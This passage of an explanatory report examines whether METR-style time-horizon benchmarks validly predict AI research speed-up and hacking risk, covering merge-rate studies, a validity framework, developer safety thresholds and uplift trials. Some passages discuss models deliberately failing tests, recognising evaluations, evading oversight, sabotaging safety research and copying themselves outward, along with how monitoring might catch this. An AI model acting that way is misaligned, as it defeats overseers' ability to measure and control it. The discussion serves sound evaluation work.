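Witkin also argues that memorised answers could distort the trend. About 34% of the tasks in the full HCAST set have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used. In 11 of them, the tasks had public solutions, and in another ten, the tasks were public but their solutions were not. Families differ in size, so these counts don't give the share of tasks at risk. Memorised answers would distort the trend only if they helped newer models more than older ones. That is plausible, since larger models tend to memorise more, but nobody has shown how much of the growth it explains.

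Other critics accept the measurements but argue that duration is a poor description of what makes work hard. They argue that the abilities people most want to forecast, such as making scientific discoveries, require new ideas that an easily checked task doesn't call for. If so, a trend in software tasks might continue for years without helping anyone predict when AI will acquire those abilities. The messiness factors don't answer this objection, because a task can score high on all of them and still need no original thought.

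METR replies with evidence, since observing that horizons grow doesn't require a theory of why. Kwa and colleagues checked whether the pattern held elsewhere. The trend in data from 2023 to 2025, excluding the very short tasks, agreed with the trend since 2019. Horizons also grew exponentially on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. They doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with 143 days for models of the same period on METR's suite. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the difference to annotators who underestimated how long contractors would need for the easiest issues.

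These checks make it unlikely that the exponential trend is an accident of one set of tasks. But SWE-bench Verified includes only issues that a program could check, which is the restriction the critics object to. The checks therefore support forecasts about more work of the same kind, but they provide little evidence about work that depends on judgement, where the objection to the trend still stands.

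### Would maintainers merge code that passes the tests?

Even within software, a passing test doesn't mean people would accept the work. In a study published in March, METR (2026) found that project maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025.

According to The Decoder, four experienced developers who maintain three of the projects in the benchmark (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The rejection rate differed between models, and LeadDev puts it at between half and two thirds of the changes that passed the tests.

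Reviewers disagree, so maintainers would reject some good code too. To correct for this, the researchers also had the maintainers review changes written by people. As an invented example, if the maintainers accepted 70% of those human changes and 35% of the agents' test-passing ones, the agents' adjusted rate would be 35 / 70, or 50%. METR's estimate of roughly half already includes this kind of correction. Before that correction, the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, according to a summary on daily.dev.

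Maintainers rejected changes for two kinds of reasons. Some changes broke other code or failed to do the main thing the issue asked for. The verifier passed these changes incorrectly, and better tests might have caught the problems. Other changes worked but were badly written. A benchmark that grades only behaviour doesn't measure how well code is written, and adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't change that.

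If maintainers rejected half of all passing changes at every task length, no agent could succeed more than 50% of the time, even on the shortest tasks, so a 50% horizon would be meaningless. Maintainers probably reject a smaller share of small changes than of large ones, because a large change gives a reviewer more to object to. If so, test results overstate success most on long tasks, and the horizon calculated from them is too long. Researchers would need maintainers' reviews of changes across a wide range of task lengths to check this.

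METR doesn't present the result as a fundamental limit on the agents' abilities. A human developer normally gets comments from a reviewer and revises the code, but the agents had only one attempt. A fairer experiment would pass the comments back to the agent and count the rounds before a merge, which would also show how much of the maintainers' time each change takes. The three established open-source projects may also have stricter standards than a company has for its internal tools. Tests can also err by rejecting valid solutions, which OpenAI found sometimes happens with tests taken from real projects.

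The study is mainly evidence about the level of AI performance. It also suggested that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, which would affect the trend, but daily.dev describes this finding as weaker.

### METR's judgement tasks

Maintainers still reviewed work with a fairly clear goal, whereas the November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks in which the quality of the result is a matter of judgement. METR chose these tasks for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, the evaluation-design task, METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. In another, models score philosophical arguments, and METR compares their performance with people's.

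On the design task, Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This is compatible with the first result if a design can clear the bar without being good enough for METR to use. It is unclear how close the best designs came to being useful, but the past year's improvement suggests that models are not stuck on this kind of work.

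Models performed worse than people on the philosophical arguments. These arguments probably came from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. METR (2026) used LMCA in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. In an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 earlier that month, METR (2026) combined LMCA with Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

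Judgement is easier to test on a dataset that already has ratings, because evaluators can compare a model's ratings with the existing ones. But the existing ratings are opinions, so a model could lose marks for judging badly or for disagreeing with the raters for good reasons. The human comparison helps because it indicates how well a capable person does under the same scoring. If people also agreed poorly with the existing ratings, a low score would be little evidence that the model judges badly.

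Neither task has to be long. A person can rate an argument in minutes, yet models that could complete software projects that take people many hours were still worse than people at it. Real projects often require such judgements at points where a mistake has serious consequences, such as when a team chooses which experiment to run next. An agent with a horizon of several days could therefore still waste most of a month-long project by choosing the wrong problem in the first week.

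### Is the gap between checkable and open-ended work growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones is growing. A plausible cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a reward strengthens whatever worked. This training needs a way to tell success from failure. Automatic checks can do that easily for code and mathematics, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

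Epoch AI's research fits this account. It found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Epoch found no acceleration on a test of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. But that test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, so Epoch could easily have missed a change.

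Company data also suggest a large gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. The benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. The paper also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The size of the gap is uncertain because 80% horizons depend heavily on the choice of curve, and the extrapolation adds further error. Four months is a short period to detect a change in growth.

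The evidence against a growing gap is either older or less precise. In METR's 2025 paper, performance improved about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones, but those results predate much of the recent training on checkable tasks, so they can't show its effect. The higher ratings for evaluation design are more recent and show progress on open-ended work, but a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" a bar can't be compared with a number of doublings.

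Whether the gap is growing also depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or as a difference in hours. Suppose an agent's horizon is 10 hours on checkable work and one hour on open-ended work, and both double at the same rate. By the time the first horizon reaches 80 hours, the ratio is still ten, but the difference has grown from nine hours to 72. The gap has therefore widened for a manager who plans work in hours, though not for a forecaster who compares growth rates. The company figures, if they hold up, would be more significant, because they imply that the ratio itself is rising.

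METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. Human raters are expensive, and their standards can shift as they get used to better work. Evaluators could reduce this shift by giving several generations of models the same open-ended assignments, mixing their work with work by people, and asking the raters to score everything at once without knowing who or what produced it.

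## What evidence would link a long benchmark to serious risks?

A government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know whether the model could do something harmful, such as taking over a company's network in an attack that lasts several days. A time horizon by itself is of little use for this decision. Inferring what harm a model could do from its benchmark score requires several assumptions, each of which can fail separately. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, developed a method for finding the assumptions most likely to fail.

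### Kane's argument-based approach

Kane asks test makers to write down every inference that leads from an observed score to a decision, and the assumptions behind each one. They then look for evidence on those assumptions and put the most effort into the weakest.

Suppose a university uses an algebra test to decide which students may start calculus. From a student's score, the staff infer how the student would do on other algebra questions, then how well the student knows the algebra that calculus requires, and then whether the student is ready for the course. If students mostly fail calculus because they don't know trigonometry, marking the algebra test more carefully won't help the staff judge who is ready.

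The same method applies to the claim "this model cannot carry out a multi-day network attack". Suppose evaluators build ten simulated company networks that would each take a skilled attacker about three days to compromise. An agent attempts each network six times and fails all 60 runs. The developer then releases the model without extra protection against hacking.

| Inference | What it assumes | What would undermine it |
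|---|---|---|
| From runs to score: the agent took over none of the networks | The verifier recognises every way of taking over a network, and no run ended because of a crash or a tight limit | A run in which the agent had full control but never opened the file that the verifier looks for |
| From score to ability on such tasks: the agent would fail on other simulated networks too | The ten networks are a fair sample, and the harness and budget bring out the best the model can do | A better harness in which the same model succeeds |
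| From such tasks to ability outside the test: nobody could take over a real network with the model | Real networks are at least as hard, and attackers give the model no more help than the evaluators did | An exercise in which the model takes over a real network with its owner's permission |
| From ability to decision: the model needs no extra safeguards | The model can't do serious harm by hacking in some other way, and the result will still hold in a few months | An attacker who uses the model for only part of an attack |

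Sixty failures are weaker evidence about other simulated networks than they seem. If all the runs were independent, the agent's true success rate could still be as high as 5% (the upper end of a 95% interval). If all six runs on a network always ended the same way, the evaluators would have only ten independent results, and the agent might be able to take over up to 26% of such networks. Repeated runs in METR's data mostly end the same way, so the correct upper limit is probably closer to 26%.

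The inference from simulated networks to real ones is probably the weakest step. An attacker can search thousands of companies for one with poor security, while the evaluators' ten networks may all be reasonably well protected. An attacker can also help the agent. Suppose an attack has four stages, and the agent has an 80% chance of completing each of the first three but only a 5% chance of completing the last. Alone, it completes the whole attack in 2.6% of runs, so it looks almost incapable. If a criminal can do the last stage by hand, the two together would succeed 51% of the time. Evaluators who test only whole attacks would miss this, so they should also start the agent from prepared checkpoints partway through.

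Some differences make the benchmark easier than a real attack. Simulated networks, for example, often have no defenders watching them, as a well-run company's network would. A model's failure on an undefended network is therefore stronger evidence that it can't break into a defended one than its success is that it can.

Kane's advice to start with the weakest inference makes a large difference. Suppose the evaluators are 99% confident in every step except the one from simulated to real networks, where they are 60% confident. The argument then has a 58% chance of holding. Increasing their confidence in the weak step to 80% would raise that to 78%, while perfecting the verifier would raise it only to 59%.

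The developer could also make a narrower claim. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a test that can't support a broad claim may still support a modest one. The 60 runs are good evidence that this agent, with this harness and budget, rarely takes over networks like these ten. But Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't generally make structured safety claims that others can cleanly verify or falsify.

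### Five sources of evidence

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by three American professional associations, list five kinds of evidence for the assumptions in such an argument: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. The list was written for tests of people, but all five kinds apply to agents.

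To check the test content, the makers of a network-attack benchmark could use reports of real intrusions to list what attackers had to do, then ask experienced security testers whether the tasks require the same things in similar proportions. It would count against the benchmark if people attempting the tasks spent most of their time on routine scanning, or if no task included a defender. Length alone is a poor guide to content. According to a June progress report by METR (2026), current agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. The agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing its source code. An attack on a company might take just as long, but would also involve people who change passwords and disconnect machines while the agent works.

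Evidence about response processes concerns how the agent reached its result. The logs of successful attacks should show it finding weaknesses and changing its plan based on what it learns. If it mostly remembered published solutions, its passes wouldn't show that it can attack an unfamiliar network. Evaluators should examine failures just as closely, because developers train many models to refuse hacking requests. A model that refuses scores zero whether or not it has the skill, so evaluators need to test a version that doesn't refuse.

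Reading the runs can also reveal weaknesses that a pass rate wouldn't show. In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and a separate, more open-ended research task. The model occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions on the software tasks. On the research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise.

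Internal structure means how results on different parts of the test relate to each other. If long attacks require a distinct ability to sustain work, agents that do well on one long attack should tend to do well on others, even after allowing for their results on short security tasks. If results instead split by topic, with some agents better at tasks involving websites and others at tasks involving passwords, whatever the length, the benchmark would measure knowledge of those topics better than it measures sustained work. A horizon residual near zero would also count against a distinct ability, because success on the separate stages would already account for success on the whole attack.

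Evidence about consequences comes from what people do with the scores. A good benchmark would lead developers to put protections on dangerous models without burdening harmless ones. It would be a bad sign if companies responded to a threshold by trying less hard to get their models' best performance in tests. Under the *Standards*, a bad outcome counts against a test's validity only when it results from something the test measures wrongly or leaves out.

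Nguyen and Fithian report that METR's time horizon chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. They also presume that it has persuaded many people that AI will earn returns for investors. These two uses of the chart require separate evidence, because the argument for slowing down assumes that horizons track dangerous abilities, while the argument for investing assumes that they track useful work.

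### Convergent, discriminant and predictive evidence

Evidence about how test scores relate to other variables comes in several forms. Convergent evidence shows that the scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability. Discriminant evidence shows that they correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities. Predictive evidence shows that they predict a later outcome.

Scores on two tests can correlate just because the tests use the same method, so the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 that researchers measure at least two abilities, each by at least two methods. Evaluators could, for instance, measure sustained work and security knowledge, each in both a terminal and a web browser. Agents' scores for sustained work in the terminal should correlate more with their scores for sustained work in the browser than with their scores for security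 knowledge in the terminal. If the scores on the two terminal tests correlate most strongly, both tests probably measure skill with terminals.

Of the 445 papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Comparing a benchmark with similar ones is easier, but it establishes little on its own, because stronger models tend to score higher on almost everything.

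Predictive evidence is more useful for decisions about risk, but safeguards make it hard to collect. If a developer puts the strictest safeguards on the models that score highest, criminals may do more damage with weaker models. Scores and damage would then seem unrelated even if the test measured dangerous ability perfectly. Evaluators can avoid this problem by running exercises on real networks, with the owners' permission and the model's safeguards turned off. They would record each model's benchmark score beforehand and check whether it predicted how far the model got.

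### Do long-task scores add to a general index?

A government could save a lot of money if a general measure of capability predicted dangerous abilities just as well. The best-known general measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item-response theory to combine many benchmarks into one score. Nguyen and Fithian describe it as a major alternative to the time horizon. Its scores aren't in an outside unit such as human time, so it can use many more kinds of benchmark, but the scores are harder to interpret.

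Published results suggest that different benchmarks measure much of the same underlying ability. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that a single dimension accounted for about 80% of the variation between language models on a set of standard benchmarks, and that three dimensions accounted for about 97%. They could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler, non-agentic tests. That is evidence against a separate agentic ability, but the agent tests were shorter than today's.

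A later analysis by Epoch, however, found a second dimension besides general capability, which separated models good at agentic tasks from models good at mathematics and images. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it. Agentic tests therefore seem to capture something that one general score misses. But a short agentic task might capture it as well as a long one, and the analysis doesn't show that this dimension is related to danger.

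In METR's original study, the logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation between tasks in how often models passed them. This strong relationship doesn't settle the matter either, because it shows that human time predicts which tasks are hard, while the comparison with a general index is about which models are capable.

Even a high correlation between horizons and Epoch's index would be hard to interpret, because both rise with each generation of models. What matters is how well long-task scores predict success on real networks among models that have the same index score. The partial correlation estimates this:

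r(L,Y | G) = [ r(L,Y) − r(L,G) × r(G,Y) ] / √[ (1 − r(L,G)²) × (1 − r(G,Y)²) ]

Here *L* is the long-task score, *G* the general index and *Y* the outcome that matters, and each *r* is a correlation across models. In an invented example, success on real networks correlates 0.90 with long-task scores and 0.92 with the index, and the two measures correlate 0.95 with each other. The partial correlation between long-task scores and success, controlling for the index, is only 0.21. With 26 AIs, the number in METR's public data, its 95% interval would run from −0.20 to 0.56. Even though long-task scores correlate 0.90 with success, the evaluators could not tell whether the long tasks helped predict it beyond the index.

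Better evidence would come from comparing pairs of models with similar index scores but very different long-task scores. If the model with the higher long-task score in each pair regularly got further into real networks, the long tasks would be worth running.

### Showing an ability and ruling one out

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something at least sometimes. If an agent takes over a realistic network and the logs show no cheating, no number of failures elsewhere can disprove that ability. Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder, because it requires evidence that no realistic attacker could get the model to succeed, even with a better harness or more money than the evaluators had.

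A model could also hide what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might evade oversight better, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Both possibilities mainly cast doubt on claims that a model can't do something, because a model can fail on purpose but can't fake a working attack unless it deceives the verifier.

The tasks also have to be hard enough. METR wanted its 38 tasks to provide a quick upper bound on the capabilities of Mythos 5, but they didn't. The model generally outperformed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR concluded that setting a bound through testing alone would require additional hard tasks.

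Padding can cause errors in both directions. The table shows two possible rules applied to the earlier example of a difficult one-hour step with three hours of routine work added.

| How the agent handles the routine steps | Result on the difficult step alone | Result on the padded task | Rule | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes one script for all of them | Horizon of 1.5 hours | Horizon of 5.7 hours | The ability is present if the horizon is at least 4 hours | False alarm |
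| Does them one by one, with a 2% risk each | 60% pass rate | 40% pass rate | The ability is absent if the pass rate is below 50% | False reassurance |

A false alarm leads a developer to pay for safeguards the model doesn't need, or to withhold a useful product. False reassurance is usually worse in security, because an attacker can do the routine work with an ordinary script and use the agent only for the difficult step, where it has a 60% success rate that the test didn't show.

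An evaluator can guard against both errors by reporting results for the difficult steps separately, alongside the result for the whole task. A long horizon shouldn't cause alarm if the agent passes the whole task easily but would do no better on other difficult steps of the same length. An agent that fails the whole task may still pass the difficult step, in which case its low score shouldn't reassure anyone.

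Claims of inability also go out of date as models improve, unlike claims of ability. METR noted in January that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its first paper, which means they doubled about every three and a half months. At that rate, a developer whose best model has a quarter of the horizon it considers dangerous would reach that horizon in about seven months.

### How developers use the results

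Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework addresses this problem with early warnings. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could do severe harm without stronger protection, and Google DeepMind tests models against lower alert thresholds. A model that crosses an alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, although Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the critical level. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level allows for a score that is somewhat too low, but nobody can say how large the gap should be without knowing the size of the errors.

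OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar first stage. Automated tests have indicator thresholds, and a model that reaches one may have a dangerous capability. OpenAI can then investigate further, for instance by having experts try to use the model for harm. A model counts as "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Models at this level need safeguards before release, and those at the "Critical" level also need them during development.

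Long tasks are an obvious way to test for whole attacks, but the definition refers to real targets, so OpenAI has to infer from simulated networks to real ones, as in the invented example. Using experts for the second stage is sensible because they can look for attacks that the automated tests left out. But this stage mainly protects against false alarms. If padding or a poor harness keeps a dangerous model below the indicator threshold, the experts may never examine it.

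Anthropic's threshold for automated research is further from what a benchmark can measure. A model crosses that threshold if it makes AI progress twice as fast as it was before AI helped. Inferring this from long-task scores would require knowing how much of AI research consists of such tasks and how much faster research would go if they took no time. Even if a model could complete every programming task, researchers might still have to wait for computing power or experimental results.

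By February, Anthropic's models had outgrown most of its tests of autonomy. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says the company's findings on capability and risk rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In its May assessment, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and question framing, and noted that the report had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the risk, before it fully automated the work. Showing that a model can't fully automate research is therefore not enough to conclude that the risk is very low.

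METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 lacked the ability, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. The absence of reports is useful evidence once many people have used a model for months, but a developer doesn't have it before a model's first release.

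The problem remained in August. A blog post on the new report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with noticeably less confidence, and that its best task-based tests had saturated. In November, after gaining access to extensive non-public data, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because models should cross an early warning threshold before the risk becomes high.

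### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

The August report also covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. Anthropic considers how a model with wide access to an organisation's systems could tamper with them or with the organisation's decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research or copying itself to outside computers. The company argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, that its models probably can't do much in secret, and that it would probably catch and limit most attempts.

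Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

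Conclusions about serious risk can depend heavily on measuring capability correctly. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is misaligned and tries to do serious harm, a 1% chance that it is capable enough to succeed, and a 50% chance that monitoring misses the attempt. The overall risk is 0.15%. If the capability estimate should have been 20%, the risk is 3%, or 20 times as high, with the other two estimates unchanged.

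Evaluators already use long-task results to help judge serious risks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon among the evidence METR considered when assessing an earlier report on that model. The August report mainly concerns Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model. METR's 38 hard tasks could not put an upper bound on Mythos 5's capabilities, so pass rates on those tasks alone can't show that they are limited. METR also considered the errors it saw in the model's work, the trend across earlier models and some information from Anthropic. Based on all this evidence, it concluded in June that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

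Performance on long research tasks is only indirect evidence about sabotage. A model that can't manage a research project for weeks might still need only an hour to plant a flaw in some code. But it would have to hide what it was doing, which ordinary research tasks don't require. METR relied even less on its own tests when it assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, drawing mainly on past trends and on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. Harder research tasks would improve these assessments, but the most direct evidence would come from asking a model to carry out harmless acts of sabotage, some short and some long, and checking whether the company's real monitoring catches it.

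## Do long-task scores match what AI does in research and hacking?

The best way to check a long-task score is to compare it with an outcome measured separately. For AI research, this could be how much faster people work with a model's help, or how quickly a company's models improve. For hacking, it could be how far an agent gets into a protected network. These outcomes have generally grown along with benchmark scores since early 2025, but nearly everything about AI has grown over the same period, so this is weak evidence that the scores could have predicted the outcomes.

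### Trials with programmers

METR ran its first randomised trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, according to METR (2026), with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. But the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

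METR bases its horizons on how long tasks take a skilled newcomer, which may help explain why the slowdown occurred even though leading agents at the time had horizons of about an hour. In METR's small comparison of maintainers and contractors, issues that took newcomers over an hour took maintainers five minutes. An agent with a one-hour horizon might therefore save an experienced developer only a few minutes, and the developer could easily spend those writing the instructions and checking the result.

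The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Both intervals include no effect, but there is better evidence of a change between the trials. Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it in the first trial, and 0.82 times as long for the returning developers in the second, a 1.45-fold improvement. If we treat the two estimates as independent, with 95% intervals, the improvement could be anywhere from about 1.05-fold to twofold. Most of the second trial's participants were new, and the comparison isn't quite like for like because the second figure covers only the ten who returned, while the first includes other developers.

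The second trial probably missed the tasks on which AI helps most. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

Suppose a developer saves 10% of the time on half of their tasks and 60% on the other half, with all tasks equally long. If they submit only the first half, the trial measures a saving of 10%, although the true saving is 35%. The bias gets worse as AI improves and developers hold back more tasks. The trial could therefore keep finding a small effect while horizons and the true effect both rise, so a weak relationship between horizons and the measured effect would prove little.

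Developers who run several agents at once also can't say how long each task took, because they often work on something else while an agent is busy. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial method unreliable for these reasons.

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but rely on people judging their own productivity. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The first estimate is for a month when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The results don't strictly conflict, because the estimates are of value rather than speed. Still, the developers' mistake in the first trial is a good reason to distrust the survey's exact figures.

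Part of the difficulty is that AI changes which tasks people do. In a separate note, METR (2026) distinguishes the tasks somebody would do on a typical day without AI from those they do once they have it, and argues that

speed-up on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ speed-up on new tasks

For example, a developer might use AI to build a dashboard in 15 minutes that would have taken five hours by hand. That is a twentyfold speed-up, but if the developer would never have built it by hand, the dashboard can't have been worth five hours of their time. Estimates of how much AI helps therefore tend to be too high when they are based on the work people do now, and too low when they are based on the work people did before AI.

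### One task, two models

In November, METR published a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), that randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to shorten the running time of the same script, which fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

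This design solves two problems with the earlier trials. Participants can't hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, because METR chooses the task. Nobody has to work without AI, so people who refuse to can still take part. The recorded time was human effort, so the result measures how much of a person's labour the newer model saves.

The pilot covers only one task, and its goal is unusually clear because anyone working on the script can run it and see whether it got faster. The 1.8 figure might be much smaller for a task like deciding which experiment is worth running. It might also differ for a lower target on the same task, such as the speed that people with Opus 4.6 had reached after two hours. Since both groups used AI, the result doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

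### From more code to faster research

Company records are another source of evidence. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the period from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) tried to work out what this implies for research, in a note with whose assumptions and conclusion others at METR disagree. The simplest version uses a standard economic model in which research needs both code and other work, such as thinking and planning experiments:

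U = M^β

Here *U* is the factor by which a researcher's total output rises, *M* is the factor by which code output rises, and β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, a researcher gets 2.83 times as much done, assuming AI helps only with code.

Kwa found that the answer barely changes if code and other work can replace each other more or less easily than the simple model assumes. It is much more sensitive to β, the share of their time researchers used to spend coding, which Kwa sets at one half after asking people what seemed reasonable. The same formula gives 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%.

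The eightfold figure may also overstate how much useful code people produce. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 when it uses a middle value of 1.83 and accounts for AI speeding up important code less than routine code. Kwa prefers a figure of about 2.5.

AI research needs computing power as well as labour, so a researcher who gets 2.5 times as much done speeds up progress by less than 2.5 times. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress rises with labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays fixed, 2.83 times the labour gives 1.77 times the pace, and doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times the labour. This could explain how Anthropic could say in April that AI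 had fallen well short of doubling the company's pace of progress, when its staff's median estimate of the gain in their own output was fourfold.

None of these steps uses a benchmark score. A regulator who wanted to estimate the pace of AI research from a time horizon would need all of them, plus a way to estimate the amount of useful code from the horizon.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

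METR also tried to measure the pace of progress directly. From August 12 to October 29, its staff worked at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

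METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

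Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that earlier Anthropic models may have scored below their true ability, which would make later growth look too fast, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR's rough guess is that AI help accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, AI would have added about 0.8 times the old rate, and other changes about 0.2 times. If the pace has risen to only 1.4 times the old rate, which is the lower estimate, AI would have added about a third of the old rate.

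Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it lists which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it notes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so a reader with full access might weigh it differently.

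A more basic weakness of the assessment, as a test of long-task benchmarks, is that its main outcome is itself a combination of benchmark scores. If developers trained their models on more tasks like those in the benchmarks, Anthropic's index and METR's time horizons could both rise faster even if the models had become no better at work that is hard to grade. The agreement between them is therefore mostly convergent evidence. The interviews and staffing data are closer to an independent outcome, but they are harder to quantify.

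The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of progress, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic has told investors that it may meet the threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and saw only the redacted version. The estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 that includes a doubling, so it can't settle whether Anthropic or Cotra is right.

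Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from the assessment puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But the extrapolation assumes that equal steps on the index represent equal gains in ability, which is as doubtful for this index as for time horizons.

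### Better at checkable tasks, still short of a researcher

METR's evaluations of individual models show that a high score doesn't necessarily mean a model can fully automate AI research. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but it was uncertain about this.

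These two judgements are consistent if the remaining obstacles are mostly in work that nobody can grade automatically, the kind METR tries to cover with its judgement tasks. They also mean that a large gain on a research benchmark was not enough to persuade METR that a model could take over research.

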